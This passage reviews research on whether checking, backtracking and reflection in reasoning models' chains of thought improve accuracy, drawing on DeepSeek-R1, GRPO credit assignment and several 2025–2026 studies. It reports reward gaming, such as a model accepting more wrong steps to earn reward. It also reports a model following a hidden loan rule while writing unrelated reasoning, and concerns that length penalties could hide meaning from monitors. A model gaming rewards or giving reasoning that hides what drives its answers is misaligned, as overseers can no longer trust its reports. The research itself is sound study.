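Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, extended this reasoning to problems with many steps and tested it. Their models are transformers, the type of network behind large language models, but have only 1, 4 or 16 million parameters and use no natural language. They multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. After each step, the model labels the step right or wrong, and one of two procedures acts on the label:

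- **Retry:** if the model rejects a step, it discards the step and tries again from the same position.
- **Trace-back:** the model retries in the same way, but after m rejections at one position it also rejects the step that led there and returns to an earlier position.

The theorem concerns a simplified problem of n steps, in which accepting a single mistake causes the whole attempt to fail. If p is now the chance of getting one step right, the model's accuracy without checking is p^n. With unlimited retries, the formula above gives the accuracy of each step, and overall accuracy is that figure to the power n. Checking therefore helps under the same condition, a + b < 1, and does not require a strong verifier. Small gains per step also compound. With the paper's illustrative values of p = 0.8, a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, retrying raises the accuracy of one step from 0.8 to 0.93, and accuracy on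 a ten-step problem from about 11% to 50%.

Trace-back is worth adding only if getting stuck is a sign of an earlier mistake. Let α be the chance that the model rejects a step from a sound position, f the chance that it rejects one from a position that is already wrong, and m the number of attempts it gets at each position. On long enough problems, trace-back beats plain retrying exactly when f is greater than α and m is greater than 1/(1 − α). In the same example α is 0.4, so m must be at least 2.

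An appendix drops the assumption that retries are independent. A model that has already failed at a step probably handles that step badly, so its next proposal is less likely to be right and its check is more likely to reject a right one. Let k be the lowest ratio, from one attempt to the next, of the chance that the model proposes a right step and accepts it. Checking is still sure to help if b / [k(1 − p)] + a < 1, where p and b are the first attempt's values and a is the highest value from any attempt. With p = 0.6, b = 0.1 and k = 0.8, the model may accept at most about 69% of wrong steps, compared with 90% under the simple formula. Checking may still help outside this limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

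Yu, Xia and colleagues trained the models on worked examples and then on the models' own steps, correctly labeled by a rule-based program. The table gives the percentage of problems that the largest model solved when it checked each part of a step separately. The "larger" problems are larger than any it was trained on.

| Problem | No checking | Retry | Trace-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 6–8 digits | 65.9 | 76.4 | 73.5 |
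| Multiplication, 9–10 digits (larger) | 9.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |
| Sudoku, 36–53 blanks | 46.9 | 57.9 | 70.7 |
| Sudoku, 54–62 blanks (larger) | 0.7 | 8.2 | 14.4 |

Trace-back helps in Sudoku because a wrong grid often contains a visible clash, such as two sevens in the same row, whereas a wrong running total in multiplication looks like any other number. This may explain why checking helped solve some of the larger Sudoku puzzles but almost none of the larger multiplications. The Sudoku result fits the prediction that reflection matters on unfamiliar problems, though the larger puzzles are harder as well as less familiar.

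One result goes against the simple theorem. On multiplications of six to eight digits, the smallest model, when giving each step a single label, accepted 3.8% of wrong steps and rejected 37.6% of right ones. These two error rates sum to far less than 1, yet retrying lowered the model's accuracy from 52.7% to 44.6%. The experiment allowed only 64 steps with checking, and the models sometimes got stuck at one position, repeating the same error. In multiplication, they also took their most probable step first and sampled retries more randomly, which may have made the retries worse.

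Learning to check also helped models that did not check when tested. With checking switched off, the smallest model solved 52.7% of these multiplications if it had learned to label steps and 2.0% if it had not. Yu, Xia and colleagues suggest that learning the labels improved the network's internal representations. Training a model to reflect can therefore make it more accurate even if reflecting during use contributes nothing to accuracy.

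They then applied reinforcement learning with outcome reward. In the largest model, accuracy without checking on six- to eight-digit multiplication rose from 65.9% to 76.3%, while accuracy with retries rose only from 76.4% to 77.8%. The gain from checking and retrying fell from 10.5 percentage points to 1.5 because the model got more problems right on the first attempt. In Sudoku, retrying improved accuracy slightly more after the training than before.

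The training didn't make the models better judges of their own steps overall. In the same multiplication test, the model went from rejecting 7.0% of right steps to rejecting 3.1%, but from accepting 2.5% of wrong steps to accepting 25.2%. The same trade-off appeared in most cases where false rejections fell substantially. The model has a limited number of steps and false rejections use them up, so it can gain reward just by becoming more lenient.

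Another experiment let the 4-million-parameter model choose whether to check each step, and replaced its labels with ones that had fixed error rates. These labels always marked 10% of wrong steps as right. When they also marked 10% of right steps as wrong, training raised the share of steps the model checked to 59.8%. When they marked 40% of right steps as wrong, the share fell to zero, although a + b was only 0.5 and checking would have raised accuracy with unlimited retries. Outcome reward can thus eliminate a check that lowers the model's reward, but it has much less effect on a check that makes no difference to the reward.

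### One score for every token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which gives each attempt an advantage of (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two right attempts get an advantage of +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with outcome reward, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, including filler.

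Some attempts may also contain an idle check, such as a second count whose result the model would ignore. If the check appears in both right attempts and in neither wrong one, it receives +1 twice and becomes more probable. If it appears in one right attempt and one wrong one, the two effects cancel. So shared credit favours an idle check only if the check tends to accompany success, which can easily happen. A model might recheck mainly when it has reached a tidy result, and tidy results may be right more often. In a small group, luck can also produce the pattern. Repetition helps too, since *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows that a recurring form of right answer collects more total credit just because it recurs.

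Shared credit can even reinforce mistakes. If a model makes an error, catches it and reaches the right answer, the error receives as much credit as the correction. Yu, Xia and colleagues therefore withheld credit from rejected steps. They found that without this change, reinforcement learning could make a model rely too much on reflection and write needlessly long chains of thought.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), can credit parts of an attempt differently because it trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this prediction is especially hard for models that reflect, since they may later revise or contradict what they have written. Researchers have since tried other ways to divide credit. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) gives more credit to steps whose information later steps use. *Know When to Stop* (2026)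 uses the model's intermediate answers to find where its reasoning drifts. Standard GRPO also has a length bias because it averages the update over each attempt's tokens, as the formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) shows.

### Vestigial reasoning

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of a chain of thought may be left over from training. Early in training, a line of reasoning might help the model reach the right answer or merely occur alongside it, and training reinforces it either way. The network may later learn to find the answer directly in its activations. After that, attempts with the reasoning do no better than attempts without it, so training puts no pressure on the model to strengthen the reasoning or remove it.

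The essay's main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The reward depended on following a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants, and on giving the reasoning and recommendation in the right format. The trained model followed the rule without stating it, and wrote irrelevant reasoning instead.

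For the essay, Arditi then forced the trained model to give its recommendation immediately, without reasoning. The share of recommendations that matched the rule fell from 99.5% to 73.6% under the original prompt, which asks for an analysis, and to 81.3% under a prompt that asks only for a recommendation. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* concludes that the network can usually follow the rule without written reasoning, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

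The gap between the two prompts shows that format matters, but the remaining 18 points could be cases where the text helped. If approvals and rejections are about equally common, guessing would score 50%, and the model kept less than two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. The rule also depends on a single fact in the application, so the network needs far less computation than it would for a hard maths problem.

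Arditi and colleagues found related evidence that training reinforces whatever accompanies success. They varied the hidden rule and recorded how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute. Training tended to increase these mentions if they initially accompanied right answers and reduce them if they accompanied wrong ones. For example, if the rule is to approve only applicants with negative net income, a model that discusses income will usually draw the sensible conclusion and lose reward. It does better if it ignores income or focuses on something else, such as the applicant's master's degree.

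Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects its final answer across 40 tasks. They cut the chain of thought short after each token and measured how much the probability of the final answer differed from its probability with the full chain. An average difference near zero means that the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the tasks with outcome reward, accuracy improved, but by this measure the influence of the reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended close to zero on 18.

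They also trained models to answer the same tasks directly. The models didn't need the reasoning on tasks where it had ended up with little influence and was too vague for another model to follow, since those that answered directly did about 5 percentage points better on average. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned did 18 points better.

Reasoning could have helped on the idle tasks too. For eight of them, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues showed the model worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. With enough examples, the reasoning became influential and final accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. With outcome reward alone, the model had learned a worse way of doing the tasks, in which the text was idle. These experiments show that idle text can survive training, but they measure whole chains of thought in a small model, so they don't show how much of a large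 model's reflection is idle.

### Pressure to write less

Text that does nothing lasts only while it doesn't lower the reward. A length penalty lowers the reward for long attempts, so a check that never changes the answer makes an attempt score worse. A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* guesses that a strong penalty would remove most such text, and the essay's author largely agrees. On the loan task, a strong penalty would probably leave no reasoning at all. The author advises against using one because it might also teach a model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, making the text harder for people to monitor.

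Length penalties were uncommon in early attempts to reproduce R1. A table in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists mostly rewards for accuracy and format, though Light-R1 also rewarded length. R1-Zero had no length penalty, but its attempts could not exceed 32,768 tokens for most of the training. When DeepSeek doubled the limit, the model's accuracy and response length both jumped. The limit had apparently been reducing accuracy, and at least some of the additional text was useful. But such a limit does little to discourage useless sentences in attempts that are well below it.

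Models sometimes reason less as they master a task. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found that the number of reasoning tokens grows, peaks and then shrinks as training on a task continues. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model learned to produce a final answer from several candidate solutions. Its responses quickly became shorter, until it typically just repeated the placeholder text from its instructions where its reasoning should have been. A version trained without any reasoning was almost as accurate, which suggests that training had removed most of the unnecessary reasoning but left some useless text in its place.

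Reasoning that seems to do nothing may still catch some errors. In *VERS* (2026), researchers stopped a model's reasoning once its answer had settled, meaning that it had given the same answer at four paragraph breaks in a row, and had it write that answer. This lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points compared with letting the model continue, and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong.

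## Counts of checking and strategy change in recorded reasoning

The belief that reasoning models succeed by reflecting began when people read chains of thought and counted how often the models checked their work or changed methods. Such counts can also show whether the answer changes afterwards, but it is much harder to tell from them what the model would have answered without reflecting.

### The "aha moment"

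The best-known example is in *DeepSeek-R1*, which prints part of a chain of thought from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x for a > 1. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and goes back to the beginning.

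The model then squares both sides of the original equation and considers squaring them again, as it did the first time. The printed excerpt ends there, before any answer. This is backtracking, but the excerpt shows no new method or corrected mistake. It mostly demonstrates the "anthropomorphic tone" in which, according to DeepSeek's caption, the model learns to rethink.

DeepSeek also counted words that signal reflection. Three experts suggested words and merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. But R1-Zero's responses were growing longer over the same period, and words like "but" and "however" turn up in any argument, so the higher count doesn't mean that a typical paragraph contained more reflection.

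The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, which may explain some of the spike, since a model about to run out of space gains little by starting again.

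R1-Zero's accuracy rose most on hard problems. On the three easiest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of maths problems, it reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while on the hardest level it climbed from about 55% to 90%. This is consistent with reflection helping, but also with the model learning better methods for hard problems and writing them out at greater length.

### Where the reflective words came from

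If the count rose five- to sevenfold, R1-Zero must already have been writing some of these words when reinforcement learning began. It started from a base model, a network trained only to predict text. DeepSeek says that the web pages used in that training included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model had seen a lot of written reasoning. Outcome reward may therefore have strengthened an existing habit. Kang and colleagues cite a 2025 blog post by Zichen Liu and colleagues, *There may not be aha moment in R1-Zero-like training*, for the view that self-reflection is often superficial and doesn't improve results.

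Training can also lengthen responses whether or not the extra text helps. For example, standard GRPO averages each update over the attempt's tokens, which creates a length bias. Suppose two wrong attempts each have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Each token gets a push of −0.001 in the short attempt and −0.0001 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong attempts less per token than short ones, and it encourages short correct attempts more per token than long ones. Over time this could make wrong attempts longer, and "wait" would then appear more often in them. It is unclear how much this bias affected R1-Zero, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each attempt as a whole and doesn't divide by its length.

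Counts from R1 itself have another problem, because DeepSeek favoured reasoning that included reflection and verification when it prepared the examples R1 learned from before its reinforcement learning. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of it to match. As a result, R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero tends to write "we". DeepSeek warns that this vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and could lead users to trust the model too much.

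Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, because they see only summaries of its reasoning. A summary might leave out a failed attempt or merge twenty checks into one, so outsiders can't tell how often o1 reconsiders or how often its first answer was already right. DeepSeek reports similar scores on the 2024 AIME for o1 (79.2%) and R1 (79.8%), but models that reason differently can get the same score. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) needed to see unaltered reasoning, so they studied open models in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought*.

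### After the first answer

DeepSeek argues that self-correction explains R1's success. On problems from 2024 competitions, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens of output. Letting GPT-4o use more tokens, by taking the most common answer among 64 samples, raised its score on the 2024 AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek says this is because separate samples can't build on one another and GPT-4o can't backtrack or correct itself within a sample.

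But R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how readily they backtrack. R1 might produce better solutions the first time. If its advantage came mainly from correcting finished answers, its first answers should be much worse than its final ones, and Kang and colleagues compared first and final answers.

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the AMC (another American competition), OlympiadBench, and MATH-500, which is the easiest of the five sets. To find candidate answers, they gave another language model each question and its chain of thought, and had it list every line that gave an answer or a value from which the answer followed trivially. This model didn't have to solve the problem. People checked a sample of 426 extracted answers and accepted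 94%. A program then marked each candidate as right or wrong.

Kang and colleagues call a reflection, meaning the text between two candidate answers, confirmatory if both answers are right or if the model repeats the same wrong answer. They call it corrective if the first answer is wrong and the second is right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory in every model, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

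Most first answers are right and need no correction, so the error rate after reflection is cut is more informative. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers as the model Qwen3-8B wrote, and stopped its reasoning at the first one. This reduced token use by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. The share of wrong answers rose by a quarter, from 15.3% to 19.1%. On MATH-500 it more than doubled, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Some of the added errors may come from the detector, which could stop the model too early by mistaking an intermediate result for an answer.

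A less strict version used a second small model to predict, from the question alone, whether reflection was likely to fix a mistake. If so, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate answer. This saved 24.5% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points.

Kang and colleagues also examined why training on text full of reflection improves models if the reflection rarely changes an answer. They took successful chains of thought that reached the right answer more than six times and made six training sets by cutting them at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Each set contained 28 million tokens. Later cuts left longer texts, so the set cut at the sixth candidate covered only 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

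Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on these sets. When the chains of thought came from Qwen3-8B, average accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest texts than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem. The researchers suggest that the models benefited from seeing several routes to the same solution.

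Training on more examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves. The chance that a right candidate answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, whether none or all of the training texts contained such a correction. The pattern was similar in the two models that Kang and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in one and 4.6 in the other, while the gain from later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

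These results favour directly trained competence over reflection on finished answers as an explanation, but better checking before the first answer could still account for some of the 7.7 points.

### Seventeen kinds of step

Counts of changed answers don't show what a check consists of. Chen and colleagues classified what the model does in each paragraph of its reasoning. They have seventeen categories in five groups: analysis, inference, judgment, suggestion and reflection. Reflection has four categories:

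- **Self-monitoring** looks for errors or inconsistencies in the reasoning so far.
- **Counterfactual thinking** considers what would have happened under a different choice.
- **Causal attribution** identifies why something succeeded or failed.
- **Strategy regulation** adjusts the overall approach in response.

Switching to another approach without assessing the old one counts as "branch changing", which belongs to the suggestion group. Strategy revision can therefore fall into either group.

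One of R1's chains of thought shows several of these together. A geometry problem gives the area of a quadrilateral inside a triangle as 288. R1 calculates from the coordinates in the problem's drawing code that the whole triangle has an area of only 81, which is self-monitoring. It attributes the mismatch to the code drawing the figure at a different scale, which is causal attribution, and starts again without the coordinates. Chen and colleagues found this sequence rare. R1 usually identified a problem, or only checked for one, without working out the cause.

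The main dataset contains 277,534 steps, mostly from R1 working on maths problems. Experts labelled 9,841 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the rest with a prompt refined using the experts' labels. Gemini's agreement with the experts was good overall (0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) but lower for rare categories, including causal attribution. This makes it somewhat uncertain how rare deeper reflection is.

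About 23% of the steps in correct chains of thought involved reflection, compared with about 22% in incorrect ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The timing of guesses and half-remembered analogies distinguished the two groups better, since these came later in incorrect chains. In one failure, when R1 had few approaches left, it brought up the number of possible Sudoku grids of a different size and used a similar formula without deriving it. Correct chains also restated earlier results more often, which may keep useful information from getting lost in a long text. The evidence for this second pattern is weaker, because the experts' own labels are consistent with no difference.

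Chen and colleagues then looked at the checks that R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, make after reaching an answer. R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. In 62 cases where one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer, Chen and colleagues cut the text after that answer and prompted the model, with examples, to diagnose the error and change its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of these cases.

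The models evidently could solve these problems but didn't do so unprompted. It is unclear whether the diagnosis made the difference, because the experiment had no comparison group that simply tried again. The experiment also included only wrong answers, so it didn't test whether the prompt would lead models to abandon right ones.

Chen and colleagues replaced individual steps in a model's reasoning on ten questions with incompatible ones and let the model continue. It often still reached the right answer, and they conclude that many steps are redundant. But the model may have recovered by detecting the error, which would be useful reflection.

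The pattern may also be changing as models improve. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model, self-monitoring was more common in correct chains of thought than in incorrect ones, though causal attribution remained rare.

### Strategy changes in a million chains of thought

In the largest count, *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million chains of thought for "reasoning shifts", in which a model abandons one strategy for a qualitatively different one. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. They also trained two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on maths. Every 50 training steps, each model attempted every test problem eight times at each of four sampling temperatures.

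A passage counted as a shift only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o classified it as a change of strategy. The procedure recorded no shift in doubtful cases. Its results agreed well with human judgments, but it misses any change of strategy made without such a cue.

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of the chains of thought. In the smallest model, answers were correct 2.57% of the time when the chain of thought contained a shift, compared with 16.44% when it did not. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable reasoning rather than a mechanism for self-correction.

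Much of this contrast comes from pooling three very different tasks. Multiplying each task's number of attempts by its rate of shifts gives the number of shifted chains of thought:

- Rush Hour: 320,000 × 14.318% ≈ 45,800
- Maths: 320,000 × 2.646% ≈ 8,500
- Crosswords: 83,200 × 1.220% ≈ 1,000

Rush Hour supplies 83% of the roughly 55,300 chains of thought with a shift, but only 41% of those without one. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles with or without a shift, so the task adds nearly 46,000 failures to the shifted group. Without Rush Hour, the comparison becomes about 15% against 28%.

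The table shows the smallest model's results for each task. The last column comes from a regression with problem fixed effects, which compares attempts at the same problem.

| Task | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Raw difference (points) | Difference on the same problem (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 20.1% | 9.6% | +10.5 | +3.3 (not significant) |
| Maths | 14.4% | 32.7% | −18.4 | −8.3 |
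| Rush Hour | about 0% | about 0.02% | −0.02 | −0.03 |

In maths, more than half of the raw difference disappears when the comparison is made within problems. In crosswords, the effect could be zero, and another table in the paper gives the raw difference for the same number of attempts as −6.2 points instead of +10.5. The evidence for the negative result therefore comes mainly from maths.

These models also improved little with training. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 31% to 35% in maths, and the two larger models gained 4.8 and 8.2 points, whereas R1-Zero gained more than 60 points on the AIME. These models may never have developed the kind of reflection that people admire in R1.

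d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested R1 too, on MATH-500. In their table, R1 was right 54.3% of the time without a shift and 20.4% with one, which makes about 53% overall. DeepSeek reports 97.3% on the same problems. GPT-4o also did worse than in DeepSeek's tests, but by only about 10 points, so something in the set-up may have been especially hard on long reasoning. The answers had to match the reference exactly after minor clean-up, and each task had a fixed limit on length, either of which might be responsible. The paper is also inconsistent about how often R1 shifted, with 4.96% in that table and at most 0.25% in the text. These figures are weak evidence about how R1 reasons when it is working normally.

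### A forced second pass

The same study also contains contrary evidence. After the smallest model answered, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried it again, adding an instruction to reconsider and think step by step. Accuracy rose by 8.41 points on MATH-500 (from 32.2% to 40.6%), by 0.45 points on crosswords, and hardly at all on Rush Hour. The gains were larger where the model had been more uncertain in its first attempt, as measured by how evenly it spread probability over possible next tokens.

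In maths, the second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right answers wrong, about 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points, although a better model would presumably spoil fewer of its right answers.

In the second pass, reconsidering coincided with better answers, even though the model's own strategy shifts accompany worse ones. This doesn't show that the instruction to reconsider caused the improvement, because every wording tried included that instruction, and a second attempt without it might also have helped. Some of the gain could even come from changes in format, as R1's five corrections did in Chen and colleagues' study.

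### Why difficulty distorts the counts

On harder problems, a model has more false starts to abandon and more odd-looking results to check, and its final answer is more likely to be wrong. Chains of thought with a lot of reflection will therefore be less accurate on average, even if every check helps a little. The number of tokens R1 uses depends strongly on difficulty. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

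Kang and colleagues found seemingly the opposite, more reflection on easier problems, but they counted only the checks that came after a model's first answer. On the harder AIME problems, models worked for a long time before giving any answer, and much of their checking could have happened then. On MATH-500, they answered early and then rechecked the answer repeatedly. Counting only these later checks may make reflection appear to go with success just because models do more of them on easy problems. The same habit can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on which part of the text is counted.

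Comparing attempts at the same problem removes this distortion but leaves a similar one, because some attempts go worse than others. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem. In 80 of them it doesn't get stuck, keeps its method, and succeeds half the time. In the other 20 it gets stuck and changes method, which raises its chance of success from 5% to 15%. The attempts with a change of method then succeed less often than the rest (15% compared with 50%), even though changing method tripled the model's chance of success when it was stuck.

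This could easily have happened in the million-trace study, whose prompts encouraged the models to reconsider when a check failed. The crossword prompt included an instruction to begin again with "Wait, we need to reconsider" and explain what had gone wrong. If the models followed these instructions, their shifts would occur in attempts that were already going wrong. The remaining gap of 8.3 points in maths could therefore exist whether shifts hurt, help or have no effect.

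Comparing the first and final answers in the same chain of thought avoids both distortions, because the problem and the attempt are the same. The gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is therefore the most informative of these counts about whether reflection works, but it covers only reflection on a finished answer. A check made before the first answer has no previous answer to compare with, so measuring its effect requires running the model with and without the check.

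## Training experiments that add or withhold reflection

Researchers can study the effect of reflection by training copies of the same model on material that contains more or less checking and backtracking, then comparing the copies' scores. If the scores differ, reflection may help the finished model while it answers, or it may have helped the model learn and no longer be needed.

### Teaching a model to correct itself

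Before reasoning models, asking a language model to correct itself usually made its answers less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had several models answer questions, review their answers for problems, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and GPT-4's from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, perhaps because asking it to review its answers made it more likely to choose wrong options that looked relevant.

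Some earlier studies had reported large gains, but their procedure checked the model's answers against the correct one and stopped the model as soon as it was right, so it could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Under this procedure, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% in maths and 89.7% in common sense. Without access to the correct answer, the models judged poorly which of their answers to keep.

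Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to teach Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to correct its own answers. The original model solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems at the first attempt, but only 41.4% after being told to correct any error. Fine-tuning it on examples of successful corrections made second attempts at best 1.8 points better than first ones. Reinforcement learning that simply rewarded the second attempt didn't work either. Both attempts improved together, and the model learned not to change its answer. The training gave the same reward for correcting a mistake as for getting the first answer right and repeating it, so it didn't favour correction.

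Their method, SCoRe, discourages the model from simply repeating its first answer. In the first stage, the model earns reward for its second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to the original model's so that there are still mistakes to correct. In the second stage, both attempts earn reward, and the second also receives a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant. The bonus raises the reward for correcting a wrong answer and lowers it for replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

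The trained model solved 60.0% of the problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It had mainly learned not to change right answers to wrong ones. The original model's second attempts corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%. For the trained model, these figures were 5.8% and 1.4%. A version trained to answer only once solved 61.8%, so learning to correct itself added 2.6 points, or 13 of the 500 problems.

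Correction mattered more in programming. After training, the model's score on a standard test fell slightly on first attempts, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but rose on second attempts, from 56.7% to 64.6%. This is a fairly clear case of reflection helping a model answer, since its first answers hadn't improved, though it required a reward designed for that purpose.

### Four habits in a number game

R1-Zero became more reflective under plain outcome reward. Gandhi and colleagues found that how much a model gains from such training depends on habits it already has. They used the same reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles to train two base models with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen began to improve around step 30, when its responses also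 became much longer.

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to count four behaviours in the two models' responses: verification, backtracking, backward chaining and subgoal setting (choosing an intermediate number to aim for).

Even before the reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama. To test whether this difference mattered, Gandhi and colleagues "primed" Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display chosen behaviours. They then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the priming examples included backtracking, Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

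Longer responses alone don't explain the improvement. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama with empty chains of thought, or with placeholder text as long as the real examples, its accuracy again ended at about 30–35%. Examples that showed the four behaviours but reached wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers.

In another experiment, Gandhi and colleagues sorted ordinary mathematical web pages by whether they contained the four behaviours. They had a model rewrite both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, then trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.3 million tokens from each group. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, the copy trained on pages with the behaviours matched Qwen, while the other improved little.

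This is the strongest evidence that reflective habits cause improvement under training. It is hard to separate the effect of reflection from the difficulty of the problem by comparing recorded reasoning, but here the same model practised the same game and only its earlier training differed. The effect was also large, with priming roughly doubling Llama's final accuracy, whereas Kang and colleagues found that reflection after the first answer added only a few points.

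The experiments show that the habits helped Llama learn, but not that the trained Llama still needed them. Testing that would require taking away its backtracking. Later in training, Qwen stopped assessing its attempts in words.

The priming experiment also lacked a comparison with solutions that Claude had reasoned through without backtracking, because every set of real solutions included it. Llama may therefore have benefited partly from Claude's orderly way of playing Countdown. The web-page experiment partly addresses this problem because its control texts did contain reasoning.

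Countdown also suits backtracking unusually well, since a player can hardly avoid trying combinations and rejecting them. When Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Backward chaining, which most resembles consequentialist planning, persisted when the examples had paired it only with backtracking, so the reward didn't always select against it.

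### One long search or many short attempts

A model that backtracks uses computation that it could use for fresh attempts. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared these two uses in very small models trained from scratch on Countdown and hard Sudoku puzzles. Some models learned from full records of a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it fails and then returns to an earlier choice. Others learned from only the successful path.

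In the test, the backtracking model wrote a single long search, while the direct model made many independent attempts and succeeded if any of them was right. Qin and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations. Counting tokens instead would have favoured the long search, because each new token takes more computation as the text grows. The direct model did better at Countdown, and the backtracking model did better at Sudoku.

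In Countdown, the backtracking model picked up the weaknesses of the search procedure whose records it was trained on. That procedure solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and larger models trained on its records did no better than smaller ones. The direct model usually needed fewer than ten attempts on the puzzles it solved. The records were also wordier than necessary. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of each search, the backtracking model performed about as well as the direct one, which suggests that the backtracking model could do that step in its activations.

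Qin and colleagues attribute the Sudoku result to the depth of the search. About 60 of the 81 cells are empty, so a model that starts over has to get a long series of entries right again, while backtracking lets it keep the entries it made before the mistake.

The test also relied on a checker that could always recognise a correct attempt. This is easy for puzzles, but for many problems nobody can tell which of a hundred answers is correct. A model that searches within one chain of thought has to choose its own answer, so parallel attempts would compare less favourably with it on such problems.

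Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap in Countdown. After further training with GRPO on puzzles it had already seen, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of new ones, compared with 57% for the search it had imitated. Its mistakes no longer matched that search's pattern, so it had apparently found a better search method. The direct model became much better on the first attempt, solving just over 40% of puzzles, but its attempts became so similar that making more of them helped little. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026), a mathematical study of how models learn to backtrack efficiently, reaches a compatible conclusion.

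### How much backtracking to teach

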